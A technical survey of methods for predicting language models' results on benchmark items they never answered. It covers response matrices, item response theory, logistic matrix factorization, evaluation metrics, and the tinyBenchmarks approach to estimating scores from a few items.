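# Predicting how a language model will do on benchmark items it has never answered

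## The table of models and items, and the kinds of gap in it

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question or task that gets its own mark is an item. Most published results give only a model's average over all the items, but that average is calculated from a record of which items the model got right. The records of many models can be combined into a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell contains a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one, and there is a gap wherever nobody recorded an answer.

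Researchers have been developing ways to fill those gaps by calculation, without running the models. Similar problems arose earlier in recommendation and testing. Recommendation services use a viewer's other ratings, and everyone else's, to guess how that viewer would rate a film. Factor models, which give every row and column of a table a short list of numbers, come from this work. Test designers estimate how a student would do on questions the student never answered. Their field produced item response theory (IRT), which works with a test taker's ability and an item's difficulty.

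Here is a small invented table, with dashes for the gaps:

| | Item 1 (arithmetic) | Item 2 (arithmetic) | Item 3 (arithmetic) | Item 4 (arithmetic) | Item 5 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Model B | 1 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Model D | – | – | – | – | – |

Models A, B and C have taken an arithmetic benchmark, but B's answer to item 2 is missing. Item 4 is new to that benchmark. Item 5 is from a new law benchmark. Model D came out yesterday.

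### Why cells stay empty

Many of the gaps exist because models are expensive to test. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on multi-step tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering only nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829.

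Plain question answering is much cheaper per item, but the table is enormous. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store of evaluation results that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A complete table would need about 50 million scores, and the store holds a little over 200,000. The table also keeps growing, since every new model adds an empty row and every new benchmark adds a block of empty columns. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) puts the number of text models on Hugging Face alone above 300,000.

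Other cells are empty because evaluators routinely discard item-level results after computing the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). OpenEval, the archive that accompanies this position paper, contains 10.7 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 items, or about 15% of a full table. Where only the averages are available, researchers use a score matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled one from public sources for 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks. Even after they dropped the emptiest rows and columns, only 23.3% of its cells hold a score.

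Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks and the rest of the table is nearly empty, so these gaps are not random. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* that 59% of model pairs in the item-level part of the Every Eval Ever store had no benchmark in common. Most tests of prediction methods hide cells at random in a much fuller table, which probably makes prediction easier than it would be in real use.

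Filled cells can also be unreliable. LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference comes from the software that ran the test. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the new marks agreed with the official ones on about 92% of items. They attributed the mismatches to randomness in how models generate text, so even an ideal predictor would get some of those cells wrong.

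### Four meanings of "never answered"

A model may have no recorded answer to an item for different reasons. Whether a prediction method works depends on where the table still has data, so a method that works for one kind of gap can be useless for another.

| Case | Example | The target model's row | The item's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cell | B on item 2 | Answers to other items | Answers from other models |
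| New model | D on item 1 | Empty, or a handful of answers | Answers from other models |
| New item | A on item 4 | Answers to other items, including some from the same benchmark | Empty |
| New benchmark | A on item 5 | Answers to items from other benchmarks only | Empty, like every other column of that benchmark |

The missing cell is the easier case because we can weigh evidence about both the model and the item. Model B got every other item right, which suggests a 1, but models A and C both failed item 2, which suggests a 0.

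A new model, D, has an empty row in the table. The columns still show which items are hard, but nothing in the table distinguishes D from any other model until D answers an item. Information from outside the table can help a little. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) estimated ability from the amount of computing that went into training, using figures for 67 models.

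When an item is new, no model has answered it. Model A's record shows that A is fairly good at arithmetic, but the difficulty of item 4 has to be estimated from its wording or other features. When the whole benchmark is new, no model has answered the neighbouring items either. The benchmark's subject, format and general level may all differ from anything in the table, and A's results in arithmetic may be little help in predicting how it will do in law.

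*Extendable Neural Matrix Completion* (Nguyen, Tsiligianni and Deligiannis, 2018) sorts film ratings in a similar way, by whether the row and the column are known or new. It includes a case that the table above leaves out, where both are new. Here, that would be a new model on a new item (D on item 4). But the paper's neural network computes a new film's position from a few ratings that arrive with it, so it could not handle a completely empty column.

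A benchmark described as "new" is often new only to the target model, and many other models already have results on it. Helm and colleagues study this situation, where the target model has answered few or none of the benchmark's items but other models' results are available. The target model's missing results form a large block of empty cells in the table, and predicting them is easier than predicting results on a benchmark that no model has answered.

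Predicting from "item features alone" normally means that the predictor uses no answers to the new item. It still needs answers to other items, because the text of a law question may suggest that the question is hard but does not show how model A and model C differ. The predictor uses the target model's answers to judge that model, and the answers of the reference models (the models whose records the researchers fit the predictor on) to learn how an item's text relates to its difficulty. Shang, Tang and He (2026) take a typical approach in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*. They estimate a few numbers for each model from its answers to old items, calculate matching numbers from the new item's text with a learned function called an item map, and combine the two sets of numbers into a probability.

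### Testing a prediction

Methods that use an item's text first convert it into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by a separate language model. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 768 numbers per question, and Truong and colleagues use 4,096. The calculation usually ends with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, an x of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. In the simplest IRT model, x is the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty.

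To find out whether the probabilities are any good, researchers take a table with known answers, hide part of it (the test set), fit the predictor on the remainder (the training set) and compare its output with what they hid. The choice of what to hide decides which of the four cases they are testing:

- A split by cell hides scattered entries and tests the missing-cell case. Truong and colleagues hide 20% of the recorded answers this way.
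- A split by model hides whole rows, or all but a few answers in them.
- A split by item hides whole columns. Zhuang and colleagues train on 80% of their questions, tune the method's settings on 10% and test on the last 10%.
- A split by benchmark hides all the columns of one benchmark together. Shang and colleagues go further and train on a single group of items, then test on a different one.

A high score on one split is no evidence about another. Zhuang and colleagues also run a test in which they leave one benchmark out while computing the models' positions. They then use some models' scores on that benchmark to predict the other models' scores, so the benchmark is not entirely new. Random splits by item can put duplicate questions in both the training and test sets, which makes the result look better than it should. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a study of how to choose the best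 model for each question, reuses the same data and discards about 3,000 questions as duplicates or as near-duplicates that differ only in the order of the answer options.

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of cells where the prediction matches the record. A probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "correct", and anything lower counts as "wrong". Accuracy depends heavily on the balance of correct and wrong answers in the data. If models get 80% of a benchmark right, predicting "correct" every time gives an accuracy of 80%.

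For that reason many papers use the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a predictor gave 0.9 and 0.4 to two correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

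An AUC over the whole table reflects both how well the predictor identifies strong models and how well it identifies hard items. Shang and colleagues therefore calculate AUC in two ways. Model-ranking AUC, which they call question-wise AUC, measures how well the predictor ranks the models that solved a given item above those that failed it. Item-ranking AUC, which they call LLM-wise AUC, measures how well it ranks the items a given model solved above those it missed. Their summary figure is the 90th percentile, which only the best tenth of items or models exceed, so it describes favourable cases rather than the typical one.

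The usual accuracy measure for predicted whole-benchmark scores is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true scores. Predictions of 70 and 50 against true scores of 74 and 48 are off by 4 and 2 points, so the mean absolute error is 3. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead report the median absolute error, which a few very bad predictions don't inflate.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple rule that any serious method should beat. One baseline predicts each cell from the model's average on its other items. Another uses the item's average over the other models. For B on item 2 in the invented table, the model's average is 1 and the item's average is 0, so the two rules make opposite predictions. A new item has no average, so the baseline has to use either the model's average or the benchmark's majority outcome. The majority rule predicts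 "correct" for every item if most recorded answers on that benchmark are correct. For a benchmark no model has taken, only the model's average on other benchmarks is available. In a score matrix, the equivalent rule gives every model the benchmark's mean score.

A model's average is the same for all items, so its item-ranking AUC is 0.5 by construction, and *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of mathematics benchmarks, reports that figure. The model-ranking AUC of an item's average is also 0.5, since that average is the same for all models, but its AUC over the whole table can be high. Truong and colleagues found that much of the predictive power in their data came from item difficulty rather than model ability. A method can therefore have a high overall AUC even if it can barely tell one model from another, so anyone choosing between models should look at the model-ranking AUC first.

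### The two main datasets

Much of the evidence on item-level prediction rests on two collections. One is the EmbedLLM set, which Zhuang and colleagues built by running 112 open models (ones anyone can download) on 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks. MMLU supplies about 14,000 of the questions. The others are GSM8K, MathQA and ASDiv for mathematics, PIQA and SocialQA for common sense, MedMCQA for medicine, LogiQA for logic, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and GPQA for graduate-level science. The models range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and include specialists in code, medicine and physics. Every model answered every question, so the table has about four million cells and no gaps. Researchers make any gaps themselves for their experiments.

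Truong and colleagues drew their table from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that publishes item-level results. It covers 172 models, both open and closed, and 217,268 questions in 22 datasets, and it has real gaps. MMLU has answers from 135 of the models, but a grammar test called BLiMP has answers from only 32, and the published sizes imply that at most 43% of the cells can hold an answer. The datasets also differ greatly in size. CivilComments, which tests whether models recognise toxic comments, accounts for 41% of all the questions, so a figure pooled over every cell would mostly measure toxicity detection. The main results avoid this by averaging over datasets. In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark also in the set, a 1 stands for a safe response rather than a right answer. Shang and colleagues reuse 11 groups of items from this collection, having dropped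 those with incomplete question text.

Both collections are old for this field, so results on them do not describe current frontier models. The EmbedLLM models stop around Llama 3, from spring 2024, and the HELM-based set stops a few months later with models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. Ro and colleagues have since collected new answers to 31,286 of the EmbedLLM questions from 260 open models, though only 104 of those models answered every question.

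The items are out of date, like the models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The newer group scores markedly higher despite the harder test. For strong models, many columns in both datasets would now be almost all 1s. Those cells are easy to predict, so predicting them correctly is very little evidence that a method can predict the items on which today's models still differ.

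## Filling gaps with latent vectors for models and items

Factor models fill a missing cell by combining evidence about the language model and the item. They calculate each cell from two short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, one for the language model and one for the item.

Filling the gaps this way works only if the table is more regular than its size suggests. Mathematicians measure that regularity by rank. A table has rank 5, for example, if it takes five fixed rows to build all its rows by scaling and adding. A rank-5 table the size of the EmbedLLM set has about four million cells, but 5 × (112 + 36,054), or about 181,000, numbers are enough to describe it. If the real table is close to low rank, researchers can estimate those numbers from the filled cells and use them to calculate the missing values.

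A table of 0s and 1s seldom has low rank, so researchers assume that its entries are generated from a low-rank table of log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and the logistic function σ turns a logit back into a probability. Each recorded answer is then a random draw that is 1 with probability σ(x), where x is the logit in that cell.

### From one ability to a vector

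The simplest factor model in item response theory is the Rasch model, which gives each language model one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b:

p = σ(θ − b)

Under the Rasch model, a language model with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 0.27 chance on an item of difficulty 2. The difference in logits between two language models is the same on every item. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the table of Rasch logits has rank 2, with one component for the abilities and one for the difficulties.

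The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

The discrimination a controls how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 0.88 if a is 2 and 0.62 if a is 0.5. Test designers normally require a to be positive, so that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item.

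The three-parameter model accounts for guessing by setting a floor under the probability of a correct answer, such as 0.25 for a question with four options. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also sets a ceiling, for items that even very strong models sometimes fail. These additions keep the basic assumption that one number describes a language model.

Multidimensional IRT drops that assumption. It replaces the ability with a vector u and the discrimination with a vector v, and gives the item a constant c that makes it easier or harder for everyone:

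p = σ(u·v + c)

The dot product u·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a model with u = (1.0, −0.5) and an item with v = (0.8, 0.4) and c = −0.2, the logit is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4, so p is about 0.60.

Two models can now rank in a different order on different items. A second model with u = (−0.5, 1.0) has a logit of −0.2 on the same item, which gives a probability of 0.45, lower than the first model's. On another item, with v = (0, 1) and c = 0, the second model has a probability of 0.73 and the first has 0.38. A 2PL with positive discriminations cannot produce this reversal.

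Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to language models in *tinyBenchmarks*, with the sign of the constant reversed. If U is the table of all the model vectors and V the table of all the item vectors, the products u·v form the matrix UVᵀ. Writing a large table as the product of two thin ones is called matrix factorization, and researchers who work on recommendation systems call this version logistic matrix factorization. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) use the formula without the constant, as p = σ(u·v), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*.

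Statisticians call filling in such a table 1-bit matrix completion, because each filled cell holds a single bit. *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* (2026) gives both multidimensional IRT and logistic matrix factorization as examples of its low-rank structure. The basic theory comes from *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012), which proves that noisy bits can be enough to recover the hidden table accurately if its rank is low and none of its entries is too large. Estimating only the probabilities doesn't require the limit on entry size.

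Some versions don't use a dot product. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, place models and items on a two-dimensional map. They start from a model's overall ability and an item's easiness, then subtract the distance between their two points, so a model is predicted to do better on items near it.

### Fitting the vectors

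Nobody observes u, v or c, so researchers have to estimate all of them from the recorded answers. They look for the numbers that make those answers most probable, which is the same as minimizing this loss:

loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], summed over the filled cells only

Here y is the recorded 1 or 0. If p is 0.60, a correct answer adds 0.51 to the loss and a wrong one adds 0.92. A gap adds nothing, since filling it with a 0 would make a model look weak merely because nobody had tested it on that item.

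The fit usually starts from random vectors and improves them in small steps. For each filled cell, the slope of the loss with respect to u is (p − y)v. Suppose the model in the example got the item wrong, so y is 0 and the error p − y is 0.60. A step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.06 × v from u, which changes it from (1.0, −0.5) to about (0.95, −0.52). The predicted probability falls from 0.60 to 0.59. The item's vector and constant take similar steps, and the procedure repeats over the filled cells until the loss stops falling.

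Another approach alternates between fitting the model vectors and fitting the item vectors. With the item vectors fixed, finding one model's u is an ordinary logistic regression, with the item vectors as inputs and the model's marks as outcomes. The procedure then fixes the model vectors, fits the item vectors in the same way, and repeats both steps.

Test theorists often avoid estimating model abilities and item parameters together as free numbers. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, explain that each additional language model adds another unknown ability, so errors in the item estimates may persist however many models take the test. Test theorists usually address this by treating the abilities as draws from a bell curve and averaging over that curve while estimating the items. Truong and colleagues do this with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The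 problem is less serious when each model has answered many items, as on a benchmark of thousands of questions, than on a short school exam.

#### Keeping the numbers under control

A more pressing difficulty is that some estimates have no finite best value. If every model solves an item, the loss keeps falling as the item's estimated difficulty goes towards minus infinity. If an item perfectly separates strong models from weak ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that these cases are more common with few models.

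The remedy is regularization, which penalizes extreme values. Tolochinsky and colleagues add a multiple of the squared entries of U and V to the loss. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the entries follow a bell curve centred on zero. This assumption is called a prior, and it affects an item's estimate less as the item gets more answers.

To measure how much priors help, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second fit on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, so much of their apparent discrimination had been noise. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

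How the parameters are estimated can matter more than which formula is used. Zhou and colleagues had results from 12 language models on 41,871 items, so each item had at most 12 answers from which to estimate four parameters. Four classical ways of fitting the four-parameter model reached AUCs between 0.69 and 0.73. A pair of neural networks that estimated the same four parameters reached 0.85. An earlier neural method based on the one-parameter model also reached 0.85, so the extra parameters did not cause the gain. The networks probably helped because they share most of their weights across items, which keeps each item's estimates from overfitting its few answers.

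#### Choosing the number of dimensions

The length of the vectors, usually written r, should be large enough to capture real differences between models but small enough to avoid fitting noise. Maia Polo and colleagues try 2, 5, 10 and 15, and keep the value that gives the best predictions on held-out answers.

The number of answers per item usually limits how many parameters a fit can estimate well. In the EmbedLLM set, a model has 36,054 answers but an item has only 112, so a ten-dimensional fit has to estimate 11 numbers per item from 112 ones and zeros. Truong and colleagues found that neither the 2PL nor the three-parameter model beat Rasch at predicting hidden cells, and they suspect they had too few language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations differed about tenfold within every safety benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all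 eight. Items can differ in discrimination even when a table has too few models to measure the differences well enough to improve predictions.

#### What the data leave undetermined

Even unlimited data would not determine the vectors uniquely. If we double the first entry of every model vector and halve the first entry of every item vector, the dot products stay the same. In the worked example, u becomes (2.0, −0.5) and v becomes (0.4, 0.4), and their dot product is still 0.6. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, replacing every u with Mᵀu and every v with M⁻¹v leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the data fix the vectors only up to a linear transformation. We can also shift all the model vectors by the same amount and adjust the constants to compensate, just as adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing in the Rasch model.

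A squared penalty removes some of this freedom, because it increases when vectors are stretched. But rotating or reflecting all the vectors together doesn't change their lengths, so the penalty still allows both. Luo and colleagues leave the axes off their maps for this reason.

None of this affects the predicted probabilities, but it limits how the vectors can be interpreted. Even if models specialized in mathematics score highly on the first coordinate, we can't conclude that it represents mathematics, because a rotated solution fits equally well and mixes the coordinates differently. Researchers also have to align vectors from separate fits before comparing them. If they want interpretable dimensions, they have to build them into the model. Paquin and Jain, for example, allow one dimension to affect only the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU and the other to affect only the remaining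 subjects.

### A faster way to fit large tables

Standard IRT software was not built for tables of this size. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested the widely used package mirt on results from 2,211 language models. mirt failed to converge on the four largest of six benchmarks. Columns that are nearly constant or nearly identical to each other can cause such failures, and both are common in benchmark data.

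Their own method uses majorization-minimization. It repeatedly minimizes a simpler function that lies above the logistic loss everywhere and touches it at the current estimate. Any step from that estimate that lowers the simpler function must also lower the loss. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so a quadratic can serve as the simpler function.

Each round has two stages. The first sets a target for every filled cell, equal to its current logit plus 4(y − p). In the worked example, where the logit is 0.4 and p is 0.60, the target is about 2.0 if the model was right and −2.0 if it was wrong. The second stage fits the factor model to those targets by least squares, the method commonly used to fit a line through points. It updates the discriminations, keeping them at zero or above, then the items' constants, then the abilities. The next round starts by recalculating the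 targets. The method builds on an algorithm for general 1-bit completion from *A Majorization-Minimization Gauss-Newton Method for 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2023).

On the six benchmarks, the new method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. When the number of items rose from 541 to 12,032, its running time grew by a factor of 104, compared with 392 and 508 for two general-purpose optimizers. Qu and colleagues also prove that the method converges if the estimates stay within bounds. An item that every model solves breaks this condition unless the user adds a limit.

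The method solves a computing problem more than a prediction problem. Qu and colleagues test it with missing cells only on synthetic data. On real benchmarks, they look at its speed and whether its estimates make sense. For example, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, estimated difficulty mostly rises with the difficulty level that people assigned. The published theory covers only one ability per model. The code includes a multidimensional version, but the guarantees don't yet extend to it because of the rotation problem.

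### How many dimensions the answers need

Truong and colleagues provide the main evidence that one dimension is enough to make fairly accurate predictions. With a single ability for each language model across all 22 of their datasets, the Rasch model reached an average AUC of 0.83 on hidden cells. With a separate ability for each model on each dataset, it reached 0.87. The training AUCs were 0.85 and 0.89, so the extra abilities did not noticeably increase overfitting. They captured real differences in a model's ability across datasets, but improved only modestly on the predictions from a single ability.

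In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that no single ranking of models can explain the answers. They fitted the 2PL to 3,000 items from the EmbedLLM set and allowed negative discriminations. Many items had discriminations near or below zero, which means that stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones, or did worse. The fit predicted that nearly all models would be right, or nearly all wrong, on 42.5% of the items, but the real answers were unanimous on only 2.7%. Yao and colleagues also compared pairs of models on GSM8K and MathQA, and found that the model with the higher overall score often missed items that the weaker one solved. They then built a predictor that works from item text.

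Both findings can hold because they concern different comparisons. Truong and colleagues' AUC pools different items, so a predictor scores well mostly by knowing which items are hard rather than which models are strong. Paquin and Jain's estimates for MMLU show that item difficulty varies more than model ability, with standard deviations of 2.24 and 1.03. Yao and colleagues compare models within a single item, where difficulty is the same for every model and only ability can explain the differences.

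Their evidence against a single ability is also weaker than it first appears. Only a much stricter theory than IRT would predict that a strong model solves every item a weak one solves. The Rasch model predicts probabilities. If a strong model has a 0.8 chance on each of a group of items and a weak one has 0.6, the strong model should still miss about a fifth of the items that the weak one solves.

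The 42.5% figure also needs care. If 80% of models solve an item and success is unrelated to ability, the best prediction is 0.8 for every model, which rounds to "correct" for all of them. At the best fit of a 2PL without a penalty, an item's average predicted probability equals the share of models that solved it. So if the fitted probabilities were instead all close to 0 or all close to 1 on items that divided the models, the estimation went wrong.

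The better evidence for extra dimensions comes from patterns that chance cannot explain. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, the model must decide whether a person in a puzzle is telling the truth. BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. No single ability could produce both results, but the second dimension here looks more like a tendency to give the same answer every time than a skill.

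On their map of the whole benchmark, items from the same task also often grouped by correct answer, most strongly for yes/no questions. In a separate test on four benchmarks, the grouping was stronger when the evaluators scored the models' preference for a letter such as "(B)" than when they scored the full text of the option. Part of a latent vector may therefore describe how the evaluators ran the test. That part still helps predict missing cells from the same test, but there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another format.

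The two-dimensional map still improved predictions after Luo and colleagues accounted for answer habits. For 100 of the models, they first fitted a separate effect for each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map then cut the average loss per hidden answer from 0.354 to 0.332, and it helped in all ten splits.

A second ability helps far less on MMLU than on BBH. Paquin and Jain estimated abilities for 1,000 language models and found a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. Using two abilities instead of one improved the total log-likelihood of the hidden answers by 243.6. This is far more than chance would produce, but they had hidden 5% of 14 million answers, so the improvement is about 0.0003 per hidden answer, roughly a sixtieth of the gain on BBH. The second ability matters mainly for a minority of models.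 Most had almost the same estimate for both abilities, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in science and mathematics.

Safety benchmarks are much less one-dimensional. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks. One common factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. This is because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one kind of test tends to go with a low score on the other. Averaging reduces the number of dimensions by hiding differences between items, which helps explain why Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that their score matrix effectively has rank 2.

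For filling scattered gaps in a table of similar knowledge questions, one ability per model and one difficulty per item are a strong starting point, and further dimensions bring small gains. Further dimensions help more when the table mixes tasks that reward different behaviour, or when the goal is to choose between models of similar overall strength. Unfortunately, the estimates are also least certain in these cases. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a factor model to 5,055 language models with complete answers to 858 items. The ranges of plausible ranks for the top five models on every latent dimension all include first place, and many are dozens or even hundreds of places wide.

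Missing dimensions also cause errors that do not cancel out. If a fit misses a model's weakness in law, its predictions will be too high for a whole group of cells, and so will the average over the completed row. Tolochinsky and colleagues run the model on some randomly chosen items and use the difference between the real and predicted marks to correct the average. In tests on up to 2,200 models, their method needed as much as 46% fewer runs to find the best model than a standard method that made no predictions.

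### Why an empty column stays empty

All these fits rely on every item having some answers. The loss can be split into one part per item. Each part adds up the errors of the models that answered that item, and the item's vector v and constant c appear in no other part. Item 4 in the invented table has no answers, so its part has no terms, and its v and c don't appear in the loss.

Any values of v and c therefore fit equally well. Suppose model A has u = (1.0, −0.5). If item 4 has v = (0.8, 0.4) and c = −0.2, A's chance of solving it is 0.60. With v = (3, 0) and c = 0, the chance is 0.95, and with v = (−2, 1) and c = 0, it is 0.08. The loss is the same in all three cases. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is zero everywhere, so gradient steps leave v at its initial value.

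The low-rank assumption does not help either. It implies that the new column of logits is a mixture of the same few patterns as the other columns, but the proportions are the unknown numbers in v and c.

Regularization selects a value for a new item's parameters, but that value comes entirely from the prior. A penalty that pulls v and c towards zero gives every model a 0.5 probability of answering correctly. A more sensible prior assumes that a new item resembles the average old one. In the Rasch model, this gives σ(θ − b̄), where b̄ is the average difficulty, so stronger models get higher predictions and the model-ranking AUC can be well above 0.5. But each model gets the same prediction on every new item, so the item-ranking AUC is 0.5.

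The same argument applies to an empty row. Model D has answered nothing, so its u appears in no term of the loss, and every value of u fits the data equally well. With a prior centred on zero, the prediction for each item is σ(c), which is the prediction for a typical model and is the same for every untested model. Once D answers an item, its u enters the loss, and we can estimate it while holding the item vectors fixed.

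The mathematical guarantees for matrix completion rest on assumptions that exclude empty rows and columns. *Adaptive Multinomial Matrix Completion* (2014) assumes that every cell has some chance of being observed. *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* (2015) assumes that all rows have equally many filled cells, and so do all columns. More powerful fitting methods have the same limit. Zhou and colleagues' networks receive only an identification code for each item, so they must be retrained before they can analyse a new one, and retraining helps only after some models have answered it. Predicting results on an item that no model has answered therefore requires an item map, which calculates v and c from the item's text or other features.

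## Placing a new model from a small number of answers

A factor model estimates language models and items together, but researchers do not have to repeat the whole fit for each new model. They can fit the items once on the reference models' answers, then hold every v and c fixed. The only unknown for a new model D is then its vector u.

Maia Polo and colleagues place new models this way, using the same logistic regression as in an alternating fit. The regression has one unknown per latent dimension, regardless of how many items the benchmark has.

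In the Rasch model, the only unknown is the ability θ, and the best-fitting θ makes the expected number of correct answers equal the actual number. Suppose D gets three out of four items right, and the items have difficulties −1, 0, 0 and 1. At θ = 1.22, the probabilities of a correct answer are 0.90, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.55, which add up to 3 (after rounding), so the estimate is 1.22.

### How many answers are enough

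A single answer gives very little information about a model's ability, even when ability is the only unknown, because the mark is just 0 or 1. Test theorists measure this information by the Fisher information, which for a Rasch item is p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all answered items. D's four answers give a total of 0.69, so the standard error is 1.2. Abilities of 0 and 2.4 are both still plausible, so D's chance of answering another item of difficulty 0 correctly could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.92.

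A hundred items that D has an even chance of solving would reduce the standard error to 0.2. Items that D is nearly sure to solve are much less useful. At p = 0.95, the information per item is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, so we need about five times as many answers for the same precision. For a strong new model, an old benchmark consists largely of such items.

Estimating more dimensions requires more answers, and the v vectors of the answered items must span all the dimensions. For example, if every answered item has a v of the form (a, 0), the answers don't determine the second entry of u. If a model answers every item correctly, a penalty or prior is needed to keep its estimated ability finite.

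Choosing each item based on the answers so far can reduce the number of answers needed. Truong and colleagues tested a procedure that always selects the item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. They aimed for a reliability of 95%, meaning that estimation error accounts for 5% of the variation in estimated ability. The procedure reached this target with 31 questions on AIR-Bench, and across datasets it needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection. But the 200 test takers were simulated, with abilities drawn from a bell curve. Real models would probably need more questions, because they depart from the Rasch formula in ways that simulated ones may not.

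### From a hundred answers to a full score

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) turns this into a practical tool for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues first fit the item vectors on the reference models. They then group items with similar v and c into 100 clusters and keep the item nearest each cluster's centre. The new model answers only those 100 items, and the logistic regression gives its u.

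Their first estimator, p-IRT, keeps the real marks on the answered items and uses predicted probabilities for the rest. With n answered items out of N, it is:

p-IRT = (n/N) × mean mark on answered items + (1 − n/N) × mean predicted probability on unanswered items

On MMLU, the new model answers only 100 of about 14,000 items, so more than 99% of the weight is on the predictions for the rest. If the factor model predicts the new model's answers poorly, collecting a few hundred more answers barely helps.

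The second estimator, gp-IRT, hedges against this by mixing p-IRT with a plain weighted average of the 100 marks, in which each item counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. The weighted average gets a share λ and p-IRT gets 1 − λ. For randomly chosen items the rule is:

λ = b²/(b² + σ²/n)

Here b is the typical error of the factor model's predicted scores, which Maia Polo and colleagues measure on reference models they left out of the fit, and σ² is the variance of the marks. If b is 0.03 and σ² is 0.2, λ is 0.31 with 100 answers and 0.64 with 400, so the real marks get more weight in the estimate as they accumulate. The method divides σ² by 4 for clustered items, because their average should be less noisy than that of random items.

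With 100 items per benchmark, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The tests included 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. On MMLU, the error stayed below 4 points for every test model except one extremely weak one. The estimates stayed accurate when the test set consisted of the newest quarter of the models, and were only slightly less accurate for 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance. An alternative method that clustered items directly by which reference models had solved them was noticeably less accurate for these specialized models.

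Maia Polo and colleagues nevertheless warned that a rapid increase in capability could cause extrapolation errors, and they recommended regularly refitting the items on newer models. Their test by date doesn't settle whether such errors would occur, because the newest models on a public leaderboard include both strong and weak ones, and many probably scored within the range of the older models.

### Predicting single items from a reference set

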